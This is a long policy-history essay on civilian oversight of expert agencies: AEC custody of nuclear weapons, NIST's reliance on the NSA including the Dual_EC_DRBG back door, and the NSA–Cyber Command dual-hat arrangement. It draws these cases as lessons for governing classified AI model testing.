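At the start of 1947 the AEC took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories, equipment, contracts and staff, along with the bombs, so it didn't have to recruit physicists one at a time. Norris Bradbury, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, now worked for David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman. Lilienthal was a lawyer who couldn't judge a bomb design, but he could ask Bradbury, whose career didn't depend on the Army. Bradbury still had a stake in who held the bombs, since leaving them with the AEC kept them close to his laboratory.

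In April 1947, three months after the commission took over from the Army, Lilienthal and others briefed Truman on the stockpile. The written report left the number of weapons blank, and Lilienthal told him orally that there were about 13. None of them was assembled, and no competent teams were available to assemble them. The US Department of Defense history describes Truman as shocked. The Army had run the programme for him before the takeover, so he could presumably have learned the state of the stockpile sooner.

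The AEC could not take over the military's knowledge of how many bombs the country needed. At first, the capacity of the AEC's plants determined production plans. In May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent much higher requirements, which it said were based on studies of targets and war plans. Lilienthal found them arbitrary. He had hoped that a special committee would let the AEC and the State Department help determine the requirements, but came to suspect that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson did not intend to include them in military planning. In September 1949, news of the first Soviet atomic test led members of Congress to push for more weapons.

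Later testimony gives some support to Lilienthal's suspicion. At hearings of the Joint Committee in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the Army's requirement at 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. At the same hearings, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, saw no need for a major expansion of production. Their disagreement suggests that "military need" depended heavily on how each service hoped to fight, and wasn't simply a fact that soldiers knew and civilians didn't. A civilian with access to the war plans could have questioned it.

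### Who held the bombs

The armed forces wanted the finished weapons back from the start. In November 1947 the general who chaired the liaison committee wrote to Lilienthal that the military needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. Bradbury replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. Defense Secretary James Forrestal then replaced the general with a civilian, Donald Carpenter, a former vice-president of Remington Arms. Carpenter also concluded that the military should have the stockpile and that the AEC should keep access to it for research.

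Forrestal took the request to the White House on 21 July 1948, about a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The joint chiefs and the civilian secretaries of all three services supported him. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes the meeting, drawing on Lilienthal's diary. Forrestal argued that divided control risked confusion in a surprise attack, that troops must handle a weapon before they can rely on it, and that bombs should be near the forces that would deliver them. Lilienthal gave the technical objections but said the main question was one of national policy, for Truman to decide.

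The air force secretary, Stuart Symington, then compared the bomb to a product that improves once salesmen take it on the road and hear customers' complaints. Truman told the group that "this isn't a military weapon", because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request. His formal reply cited public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of existing methods and the world situation.

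Truman's decision is a counterexample to the deference described in *Principals with Agency*, because he overruled unanimous military advice in the middle of a crisis. He could cite his own experts at the AEC, who said the existing system worked better. Their advice can't have been his only reason, because he had already said repeatedly that he never wanted to use the bomb again. But without the AEC, he would have had only his own misgivings to set against Forrestal's claims about readiness.

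His refusal had less effect at the storage sites. The AEC had too few staff to look after the weapons and relied on military technicians. By 1950 one permanent storage site, codenamed Baker, had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs under AEC supervision. The soldiers had become competent by doing the civilians' work, so Bradbury's technical objection no longer held. From then on the weapons passed to the military in stages, which the US Department of Defense history sets out.

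| Date | Presidential decision |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | Truman gives the military 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear parts, for training |
| Later in 1950 | Truman sends more non-nuclear parts to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers, while the AEC keeps the nuclear parts in the United States |
| April 1951 | Truman approves the first transfer of nuclear parts, a small number for Guam |
| September 1952 | Truman accepts military custody of all weapons abroad and of those needed for readiness at home |
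| June 1953 | Dwight Eisenhower releases nuclear parts to match some of the non-nuclear parts already deployed |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower approves wider deployment, but the AEC keeps any weapon above 600 kilotons |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military the deployed high-yield weapons too, bringing its share to about four-fifths of the stockpile |
| February 1967 | Lyndon Johnson orders the transfer of the remainder |

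Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as AEC chairman, nearly missed the 1951 decision. He somehow heard that the joint chiefs had asked for nuclear parts and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the request by the time he saw Dean.

The AEC's custody of high-yield weapons became little more than a formality. Eisenhower wanted these weapons to stay with the AEC even on military bases. A 600-kiloton bomb, for example, is about 40 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The AEC posted civilian custodians to bomber bases and ships, where they depended largely on military networks to communicate with their own headquarters. The joint chiefs complained that the custodians slowed everything down. In 1956 the AEC began replacing them with military representatives, and eventually the commanders of the bases and ships became its custodians. These officers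 then held the weapons on the AEC's behalf, although the AEC was supposed to keep the weapons from them.

That year Eisenhower also approved the automatic transfer of every finished weapon in an emergency, which certain military commanders could declare without asking him. By 1966 the AEC held only about 6% of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the rest, which would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year.

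Wellerstein stresses that no single decision transferred the bombs to military custody. By his figures, the United States had about 1,000 when Eisenhower took office in 1953, and the AEC held all but a few dozen. When Eisenhower left in 1961, it had some 18,000, and the military controlled 90%. Wellerstein gives three connected reasons: the Soviet bomb made speed more important, later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal, and new designs sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, so civilians could no longer keep it in a separate vault. He adds that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the priority, so the sealed designs were a result of the policy at least as much as a cause of it.

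Before developing the agency theory described in the previous section, Peter Feaver analysed this history in *Guarding the Guardians* (Feaver 1992) as an "always/never dilemma". Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise. Measures that serve one goal tend to weaken the other. For example, keeping a bomb's core in a civilian vault makes the bomb hard to misuse but slow to launch. Feaver distinguished assertive control, in which civilians are closely involved in how the military handles the weapons, from delegative control, in which they leave this to officers. Civilian custody was a very assertive form of control. As warning times fell from hours to minutes, the "always" goal mattered more, and presidents delegated more control to the military.

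The president kept the legal power to decide whether to use atomic weapons even after the civilian commission lost custody of them. NSC-30, a policy paper that Truman tacitly approved in September 1948, reserved that decision for the president. The Arms Control Association says this authority has never been in dispute, while the administration of the arsenal has changed a great deal. The distinction is sound in law but understates how much custody matters in practice. Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some situations, including air defence, and they could act on it quickly only because they already had the bombs. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* likewise warns that concessions to military expertise can make a president's control precarious.

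### The congressional committee that went to look

Congress was the most effective check on the military in these years. When it revised the Act in 1954, it required the Defense Department to keep the Joint Committee fully informed about its atomic work, including matters still under discussion. In 1958 it gave itself 60 days to veto any agreement on military nuclear cooperation with an ally.

In late 1960 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield toured nuclear bases in Europe and found complete American weapons on allied aircraft and missiles, ready for use within minutes. The law forbade foreign governments to possess them, and the Defense Department had told Congress in 1958 that the nuclear parts would stay separate. Officials argued that the weapons remained in American possession as long as an American custodian was nearby. The committee doubted this, and complained that no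 one had told it when the NATO commander ordered this alert in January 1960. It added that giving the committee information only on request did not satisfy the department's legal duty.

The subcommittee also recommended fitting a permissive action link, a lock that prevents a weapon from being armed without the right code, to every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. The new president, John F. Kennedy, was already reviewing nuclear policy. By June 1965 a presidential directive required the locks on nuclear weapons for NATO commands in continental Europe. According to the Pentagon's own history, the department had won custody but was about to lose "the war for control", and the committee's report may have been decisive. The locks restored some of the control that civilians had lost along with custody, without requiring an AEC employee at every base.

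Unlike most overseers, these legislators had clearances, a specialist staff and a legal right to be kept informed, and they could compare what they saw on a runway with what officials had testified. Possession was also fairly easy to check, because a legislator can see whether a bomb is attached to a German aircraft without understanding how the bomb works.

### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act also opened atomic energy to private companies. It left the AEC responsible for making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes the AEC trying to ensure safety without requirements so heavy that they would stop the industry growing. During the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's rules, including those on radiation, were too weak.

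Secrecy made such complaints harder to settle. The AEC controlled much of the technical information, so critics of reactor safety had to argue with an agency that held the evidence and wanted the reactors built. The Joint Committee did much of its work behind closed doors and had access that other members of Congress lacked. This concentration of knowledge made the committee formidable in Europe, but it also left few informed outsiders in the United States.

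The AEC tried to deal with the conflict internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different location in 1963. In 1973 it asked for a full legal separation. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the AEC's two successors opened on 19 January 1975, according to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories and weapons work, and became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

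So civilian status had not made the AEC impartial. CAISI has a similar problem, because the Commerce Department also exists to promote American business.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

People who compare AI with the bomb often think of the wartime race and pay less attention to the 1946 settlement. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually run such a project, with AI companies working for it much like defence contractors. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever drew on the later, international side of nuclear history when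 they suggested in *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Others think the comparison misleads governments. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be impossible to hide and might provoke China to sabotage it, though they also borrow heavily from nuclear deterrence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments cannot keep AI from spreading because the knowledge needed to build it is too widely shared, and that concentrating AI in a few hands would make society more fragile.

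The most obvious difference between atomic energy and AI is ownership. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs, the uranium and the plants, so Congress could move them to a new agency by statute. Private companies own the frontier AI models and can sell them to the public. To copy the 1946 Act, Congress would first have to buy or seize the models.

That is a good reason to doubt that a new AEC could take charge of AI, but it matters less for control of the tests. The government owns the classified benchmark, the secure facilities and the work of the NSA's staff. Congress could give these to a civilian agency without taking any company's property, much as it gave the AEC Los Alamos. But Los Alamos existed to design bombs and could keep doing so under a new employer, whereas the NSA's hackers know what a real attack looks like because they carry out intelligence operations. If they moved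 to the Commerce Department and stopped, their knowledge would slowly go out of date. If they stayed at the NSA and only advised, the civilians would be much like the 11 AEC employees at Baker, formally in charge of work that other people did.

Physical custody of a bomb has no good equivalent in AI either, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them. A lock can stop a stolen bomb from working, but no president can recall weights once a company has published them. The decision whether to release a model therefore matters more than the handover of any single weapon did.

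The Joint Committee is easier to copy, because it didn't depend on who owned the technology. Congress could give a committee overseeing classified AI tests the same clearances, staff and right to information. That committee would have to work much faster, though. Holifield's subcommittee reached Europe months after the alert had begun, while Executive Order 14409 allows only 30 days.

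## Encryption standards: a civilian standards body that relied on the NSA

When Congress put civilians in charge of the atomic bomb, it also gave them the weapons laboratories. About 40 years later, Congress made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), responsible for protecting the government's unclassified computers, but it left most of the experts at the NSA.

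NIST publishes encryption standards, which are methods for scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Federal departments have to use these standards and companies around the world choose to, so a hidden flaw in one would expose banks and hospitals too. The NSA knew far more about encryption than NIST did, but it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, and a strong standard can make interception harder. The NSA faces the same conflict when it has to choose between disclosing a software flaw and exploiting it.

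### How the NSA changed DES

The National Bureau of Standards was already taking the NSA's advice in the mid-1970s, when it turned an IBM cipher called Lucifer into the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The final version had new S-boxes, the tables a cipher uses to swap one pattern of bits for another, and nobody explained the change. It also had a much shorter key, and outsiders suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher.

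The critics who suspected that the NSA had weakened DES by changing its S-boxes (substitution tables) were wrong. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Steve Lipner of Microsoft explains that the new tables protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between messages carry through to their encrypted forms. Academic researchers discovered the attack only well after DES became a standard, and the NSA could hardly have explained the change without revealing it. The NSA later corrected a flaw in its own design for the Secure Hash Algorithm, which produces a short fingerprint of a document. According to Ron Rivest of MIT, it never published the reason for that change either.

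The suspicion about the key was better founded. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, writes in the same review that the first proposal for DES had a 64-bit key and that the NSA argued for 56 bits. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the cut made trying every key 256 times quicker. Felten knew of no technical reason for it, though Lipner points out that a key shorter than Lucifer's 128 bits made DES easier to build into the hardware of the time. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, estimated that a 56-bit key would have been adequate until about 1977. DES became a standard that year, and NIST did not withdraw it until 2004.

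The NSA strengthened DES against a sophisticated attack that others might discover, but left it open to a brute-force attack that needed enormous computing power. That would suit an agency that wanted a cipher only it could break. But NIST has no written record of how the Bureau settled on 56 bits, so the motive remains a guess. In answers that PRIVACY Forum published, the NSA said it was unaware of any weaknesses in DES when properly implemented and used as intended. This doesn't settle much, because everyone could see that the key was short.

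### NSDD-145 and the Computer Security Act

In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenage hacker, and asked his advisers whether something like it could happen, according to a book by Fred Kaplan quoted in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016). In September 1984 he signed National Security Decision Directive 145. The directive, published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives two main reasons for action. Foreign governments were exploiting electronic systems, and terrorists and criminals could do the same. Pieces of unclassified information could also reveal secrets when combined. The second reason brought civilian departments within the NSA's remit, because it made almost any government computer a matter of national security.

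The directive made the director of the NSA "National Manager", with authority to "review and approve all standards" for securing telecommunications and computers. The Bureau could still issue computer security standards, but only if a steering group had approved them. The president's national security adviser chaired the group, and the commerce secretary, to whom the Bureau reported, had no seat on it. An assistant defence secretary chaired a lower committee, which the NSA staffed and where Commerce had one of about 20 votes.

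The directive had some civilian support. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called it a positive step towards a policy for protecting sensitive information. But the NSA had helped to write its own instructions. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal memo that the privacy group obtained under freedom of information law. In it, an assistant to the NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the Bureau from the work. In Feaver's terms the agent wasn't shirking, because the president signed the order.

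The *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988, gave the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) back responsibility for standards to protect sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The Bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate, whereas Executive Order 14409 puts NIST in the consultative role. The commerce secretary could make the standards compulsory. The president could reject or change them, but had to do so personally and tell two congressional committees.

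### The 1989 memorandum

In March 1989 the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, and NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, signed a memorandum of understanding on how the two agencies would work together. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) reported it as an agreement to strengthen protection. The memorandum set up a working group of six, three from each agency, to review any NIST plans for new security techniques for consistency with national security before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not resolve a disagreement within 60 days, either could take it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and from there it might go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter in the meantime.

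Six weeks later, Socolar (1989) told a House subcommittee about GAO's objections in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*. He thought the memorandum gave the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. Under the memorandum, a president could stop a standard before the commerce secretary issued it, without notifying Congress as the Act required. The memorandum also listed research duties for the NSA but none for NIST, and committed NIST to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without further evaluation.

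NIST replied that the review applied only to proposed research in new areas and gave the group no power over standards. Socolar answered that the NSA could still delay a project for a long time. A deadlock would usually favour the NSA, since it was usually the side that preferred inaction. Socolar also acknowledged that the wording might matter less than how firmly the commerce secretary used their legal powers. The two agencies kept the arrangement until 2010, when a new memorandum dropped the 60-day procedure but kept the review before disclosure.

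NIST was in a weak position to argue with the NSA. Rivest describes the NSA as having the world's largest collection of cryptographers, while NIST in 2014 had "just a handful". Their budgets differed even more. *The Washington Post* reported from a leaked document that the NSA had requested $10.8 billion for 2013, while NIST (2015) described a significant expansion of its cryptography funding, an increase of $6 million. More money might not have been enough, since the National Academies found that both agencies' main missions limited their work on computer security, and that government agencies were poorly placed to represent users outside government.

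### Dual_EC_DRBG and the hidden number

The NSA's influence did the most damage in a standard for generating random numbers. Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers make them with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a secret starting number into a long stream of random-looking digits. Someone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the cipher is.

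In the early 2000s the NSA proposed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG to X9, a standards committee for the financial industry. It uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, so a point can be multiplied by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards from two points to the number that connects them is practically impossible if the number is large enough.

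The standard published two points, P and Q. At each step the generator multiplies Q by its current secret number to produce an output, and multiplies P by the same number to get its next secret number. Suppose P is 7 times Q and the current secret number is 5, so the output comes from 5Q. An eavesdropper who knows about the 7 can multiply the output by it to get 35Q. This is the same as 5P, which gives the generator's next secret number. From then on the eavesdropper can calculate everything the generator will produce. Everyone else can see P and Q but can't find the 7, which in reality is a number with dozens of digits.

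The real generator drops a few bits from each output, so the eavesdropper has to guess them and check the guesses against later output. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a research site about the algorithm, says 32 bytes of output are enough. Whoever chooses the points P and Q can easily choose a number connecting them first and keep it, and the NSA supplied both points.

The weakness was never much of a secret among specialists, as the dates from Project Bullrun and the 2014 review show.

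| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | NIST staff ask a company, Cygnacom, about the origin of P and Q, and hear that the NSA has said not to talk about it |
| January 2005 | Two inventors at the encryption company Certicom seek a patent that describes the back door and how to avoid it |
| 2005 | Members of the X9 committee, including NIST, know that a back door is possible |
| 2006 | Researchers show that the output is not random enough, and NIST publishes the standard anyway |
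| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson present the back door at a major cryptography conference |
| November 2007 | Bruce Schneier writes about it in *Wired*, and NIST replies that it has "no plans to withdraw the algorithm" |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and within days NIST advises against using the algorithm |
| April 2014 | NIST removes it from the draft of a revised standard |
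| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final version without it |

The leaked documents described a programme called SIGINT Enabling, which cost about $250 million a year according to newspaper reports. Two of its aims were to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for public-key technologies, the branch of encryption that includes elliptic curves.

The Defense Department was already using the NSA's algorithm and points, and the NSA said it wanted them in the standard so that existing devices would qualify for NIST's validation scheme. It also told NIST that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way, which Lipner thought might be literally true. Preneel found the argument about existing devices very weak, because two computers don't need the same random-number generator to communicate, so NIST could have allowed other points without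 breaking compatibility.

None of this proves that the NSA kept the connecting number. Lipner saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt to undermine the algorithm, while Felten thought a back door highly likely and Rivest thought it almost certain. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of "Extended Random"* remarks that some innocent explanation could always loosely fit the evidence in such cases. But the response to the 2006 finding makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. NIST could have made the output more random by discarding more bits, but the NSA said this was unnecessary. Discarding more bits would also have made the back door impractical, because each discarded bit doubles the number of guesses an eavesdropper has to make. Project Bullrun reports that the NSA knew about the possible back door by 2005. The agency could have ended the suspicion by helping NIST choose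 new points in public.

The algorithm's effect on users is uncertain. NIST had validated over 50 products that contained it, and some versions of BSAFE, a widely sold encryption library, used it by default. Rivest thought few people may have used it. Users could generate their own points, but the standard discouraged this, and NIST knew of nobody who had asked to have alternatives validated.

### Why NIST gave way

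The Act had made NIST responsible, and NIST could have left the algorithm out. Felten concluded that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment" and deferred to the NSA. At the time, NIST employed nobody who specialised in elliptic curves. Its staff were short of time and concentrated on the other generators in the standard, which they understood better. They also adopted much of X9's text without re-examining it, although that committee worked by compromise and NIST was supposed to decide for itself.

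Lack of expertise only partly explains this case, though the usual lesson drawn from it is that a legal mandate does little for an agency that can't tell when to use it. By 2007 outsiders had explained the back door clearly enough for a magazine column, and NIST's experts could follow the argument. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The first question depended on the NSA's honesty, which NIST couldn't check. Even a lawyer running the agency could have asked the second, because it needs very little mathematics.

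This supports the argument in *Principals with Agency* that civilians often defer even when they have other advice. It also suggests that a minister who has to rely on an agency's test of an AI model can ask whether the agency could have skewed the test without anyone noticing, even if she has no way of finding out whether it did.

### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee, which advises the institute, to bring in outside experts. The committee brought in seven: Lipner, Felten, Preneel, Rivest, Vint Cerf of Google, Ellen Richey of Visa and Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute. Federal rules on advisory committees prevented a joint report, so each expert wrote a separate one. The committee drew its July 2014 recommendations from all seven reports.

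NIST was candid with the experts, but they had only a few weeks and saw few original documents. The NSA had to review its correspondence with NIST before the experts could see it, so their inquiry into the NSA's influence depended partly on the NSA's permission. Nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but said he could not tell whether anyone there had known of a back door.

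NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology said NIST could seek the NSA's advice but must be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". The committee also said NIST should hire more specialists and make more use of outside ones. Rivest suggested starting with a team of about 40 cryptographers, and wanted all communication with the NSA about standards to be in writing and public. Richey proposed recording the NSA's contributions, having someone independent review them, and possibly excluding the NSA from final decisions on its own proposals.

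Lipner and Preneel disagreed about how far NIST should keep its distance from the NSA. Lipner thought it would be shortsighted not to use the NSA's expertise. Preneel would ideally have ended NIST's duty to coordinate with the NSA, which NIST explains was continued by a 2002 law. Lipner and Richey also disagreed about who should settle disputes. Lipner wanted NIST to take them to the White House, where officials could weigh security against trade and the country's reputation. Richey opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. Lipner's approach fits Kohn's definition of civilian control better, while Richey's gives more protection to technical staff whose answers are unwelcome. Richey seems to have the better case for encryption, because a president could secretly approve a back door, and the standard would then mislead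 everyone who used it despite being under full civilian control.

### What NIST changed

NIST promised to disclose all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also began to require that the NSA's contributions and authorship be acknowledged in each standard, because the NSA's clearance process had sometimes kept names out. It said it would revise the memorandum. In March 2016, it published the final rules for developing its cryptographic standards (NIST 2016).

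NIST was slower to hire cryptographers. At the 2014 meeting, the Visiting Committee's chairman had said of NIST's resources that "this is mission impossible", according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). Two years later, FCW's *NIST is looking for a few good cryptographers* (2016) reported that NIST planned to add about 15 over five years. Even with all of them, NIST would probably have fallen well short of Rivest's 40. The head of its computer security division said that NIST would keep working with the NSA, but he distinguished this from depending on it.

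Open competitions did more to reduce that dependence. NIST had already used them to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES, and the hash standard SHA-3, and the reviewers praised both. Anyone may submit a design to a competition, everything about the design is public, and rival teams try to break it. Their attacks give NIST expertise it could never afford to hire, and no single agency controls that expertise because it comes from many countries.

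In 2016 NIST opened its largest competition, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if built, would break most of the public-key encryption now in use. NIST received 82 submissions by the 2017 deadline and accepted 69. Over several rounds, researchers published attacks, designers repaired or withdrew their entries, and NIST explained in public reports why it kept some and dropped others. In July 2022 it chose four designs and kept others, including SIKE, for further study. Within weeks, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST issued the first three finished standards in August 2024, about seven and a half years after its call for proposals.

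That is far too slow for testing AI models, and the method also depends on publication. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret, but a set of hacking tasks loses much of its value once a model can train on it. Governments could still use a smaller idea from the case. Felten advised NIST to drop the algorithm, but wrote that if NIST kept it, choosing P and Q at random in a public ceremony would be better than accepting the NSA's points. Nobody would then have had to trust the NSA. A civilian agency could similarly draw the tasks for each AI test at random from a larger pool that the NSA had written. This would stop the NSA from picking tasks to suit a particular model, but someone outside the NSA would still have to check the pool.

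## Cyber Command and the NSA: one chief, two missions

NIST and the NSA were at least separate agencies, so when they disagreed about an encryption standard, each had a chief who could take the dispute to someone more senior. The NSA and US Cyber Command, the part of the military that fights in computer networks, have shared a chief since 2010, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat". This officer, a general or admiral, gathers intelligence from foreign networks as director of the NSA and attacks or defends networks as head of Cyber Command.

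### Why Cyber Command needed the NSA

Spying on a network and attacking it begin the same way. Somebody finds a flaw in the software, writes code to exploit it, gets in unnoticed and works out how the system fits together, which can take months. The two jobs differ only after that, when a spy copies the files and an attacker deletes or corrupts them.

The NSA already had long experience of breaking into networks when Cyber Command opened. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that the agency initially gave the command personnel, equipment and other resources. Without them, the command would have had to build its own tools and might have unknowingly entered networks where the NSA was already listening. Sharing a chief also made it hard for the agency to refuse to help.

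The command has since become much busier, carrying out over 8,000 offensive and defensive missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). But it still shares resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, with the NSA, according to Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026).

### Speed against a second opinion

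Suppose NSA analysts have been reading a hostile group's server for a year, and Cyber Command wants to wipe it before the group can use it in an attack. Wiping it would end the flow of intelligence and might reveal how the NSA got in. A single chief can hear both sides and decide that afternoon. With two chiefs, the dispute might go to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the chance to act could be gone by the time they settled it.

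Speed is the main argument for keeping the dual hat. General Joshua Rudd, who holds both posts, told senators in April 2026 that the arrangement lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". Supporters also point out that both organizations can draw on the same people and tools, and that one chief can see what both are doing.

If Cyber Command and the NSA had separate chiefs who disagreed, they would have to explain to a civilian what each stood to lose, and the civilian would learn that there was a choice to make. A single chief can settle the matter before any civilian hears of it. In terms of Feaver's agency theory, rivalry between two agents lets the principal monitor them with little effort, and the dual hat removes that rivalry. This may be the best argument for separating the two jobs, though critics more often complain that they are too big for one person.

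The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan* reports other complaints from critics. Some people in the intelligence world think Cyber Command hoards resources that belong to the NSA. Others dislike having a uniformed officer run the world's largest spy agency, which gives one person a great deal of power over both surveillance and warfare.

### Presidents who wanted to end it

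In December 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group that Barack Obama had appointed advised him to separate the two jobs. It also wanted the next NSA director to be a civilian and most of the NSA's defensive work to move to a separate agency. A few days before it published the group's report, the White House announced that it would keep a single chief.

Three years later Obama had changed his mind, but Congress had made a split harder. The defence authorisation act for 2017 bars the defence secretary from ending the dual hat until he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly certify that this wouldn't put Cyber Command's effectiveness at unacceptable risk. Among other things, they must confirm that the command has the infrastructure, cyber weapons, intelligence collection and training it needs. Obama signed the act but objected to this part, saying the command had matured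 enough to need its own leader.

These conditions make sense as a safeguard against a president splitting the two bodies carelessly. But they also require a serving officer, the chairman, to agree before civilians can reorganise the agencies, which is hard to reconcile with Kohn's definition of civilian control. A president could replace an uncooperative chairman, but that would be a drastic step to take over a reorganisation.

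Donald Trump tried to end the dual hat in the last weeks of his first term and failed. In 2022 Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led a review for the Biden administration. It found "substantial benefits" and "compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure", according to Paul Nakasone, whom The Record quotes. Nakasone has held both posts himself, so he is not a neutral source.

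Before Trump's second term, his advisers revived the idea of giving Cyber Command and the NSA separate chiefs. In April 2025 he fired General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, along with Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA. But by about September the administration had quietly dropped the plan, apparently without any White House document recording the decision. The Record reports that the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the secretary of state had concluded that splitting the leadership would take up to three years, and rebuilding the two organisations another three. If that estimate came from the NSA and Cyber Command, the three officials would have had trouble checking it.

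The chairman, General Dan Caine, and senior members of Congress from both parties favoured the dual hat, so the military did not simply get its way over the civilians. The episode shows that a president can dismiss the head of these agencies in a day and still be unable to separate them within a four-year term. The 2010 arrangement was meant to help a new command get started, and each year of sharing has made it harder to undo.

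The Senate confirmed Rudd to both posts by 71 votes to 29, after nearly a year without a permanent holder, according to SecurityWeek's *Senate Confirms Joshua Rudd to Lead NSA and US Cyber Command*. He had told senators in January 2026 that he would be objective about the dual hat, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat*, but his written testimony already praised its advantages. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* notes that he had no direct experience in cyberspace. The chief of both bodies may therefore also depend on specialists whose work he can't easily check.

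The dual-hat arrangement was still in place in the autumn of 2026. In September Rudd began to reorganise the NSA into five centres, including one for cybersecurity and one for AI, and Matishak found it unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. Congress was also considering a separate military service for cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) says that this question is closely tied to whether to keep the dual hat.

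### Keep a flaw or disclose it?

The conflict between attack and defence is sharpest when the NSA discovers a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about. If the agency tells the maker, everyone who installs the fix becomes safer, including the NSA's targets. If it stays quiet, it can use the flaw to break in, but so can anybody else who finds it.

Since 2010 the government has had a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests of the agencies involved). Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends either keeping the flaw secret or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would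 affect their own operations. The agency that found the flaw can bring in experts to argue its case. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to report it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year until somebody discloses or fixes the flaw, and within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are already using it. The board can also take a middle course, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

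The board includes the NSA, Cyber Command, the CIA and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. A revised charter in 2017 also gave seats to the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office. So some members would rather exploit flaws, others would rather fix them, and several want to do both. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and the dispute can in principle reach the president.

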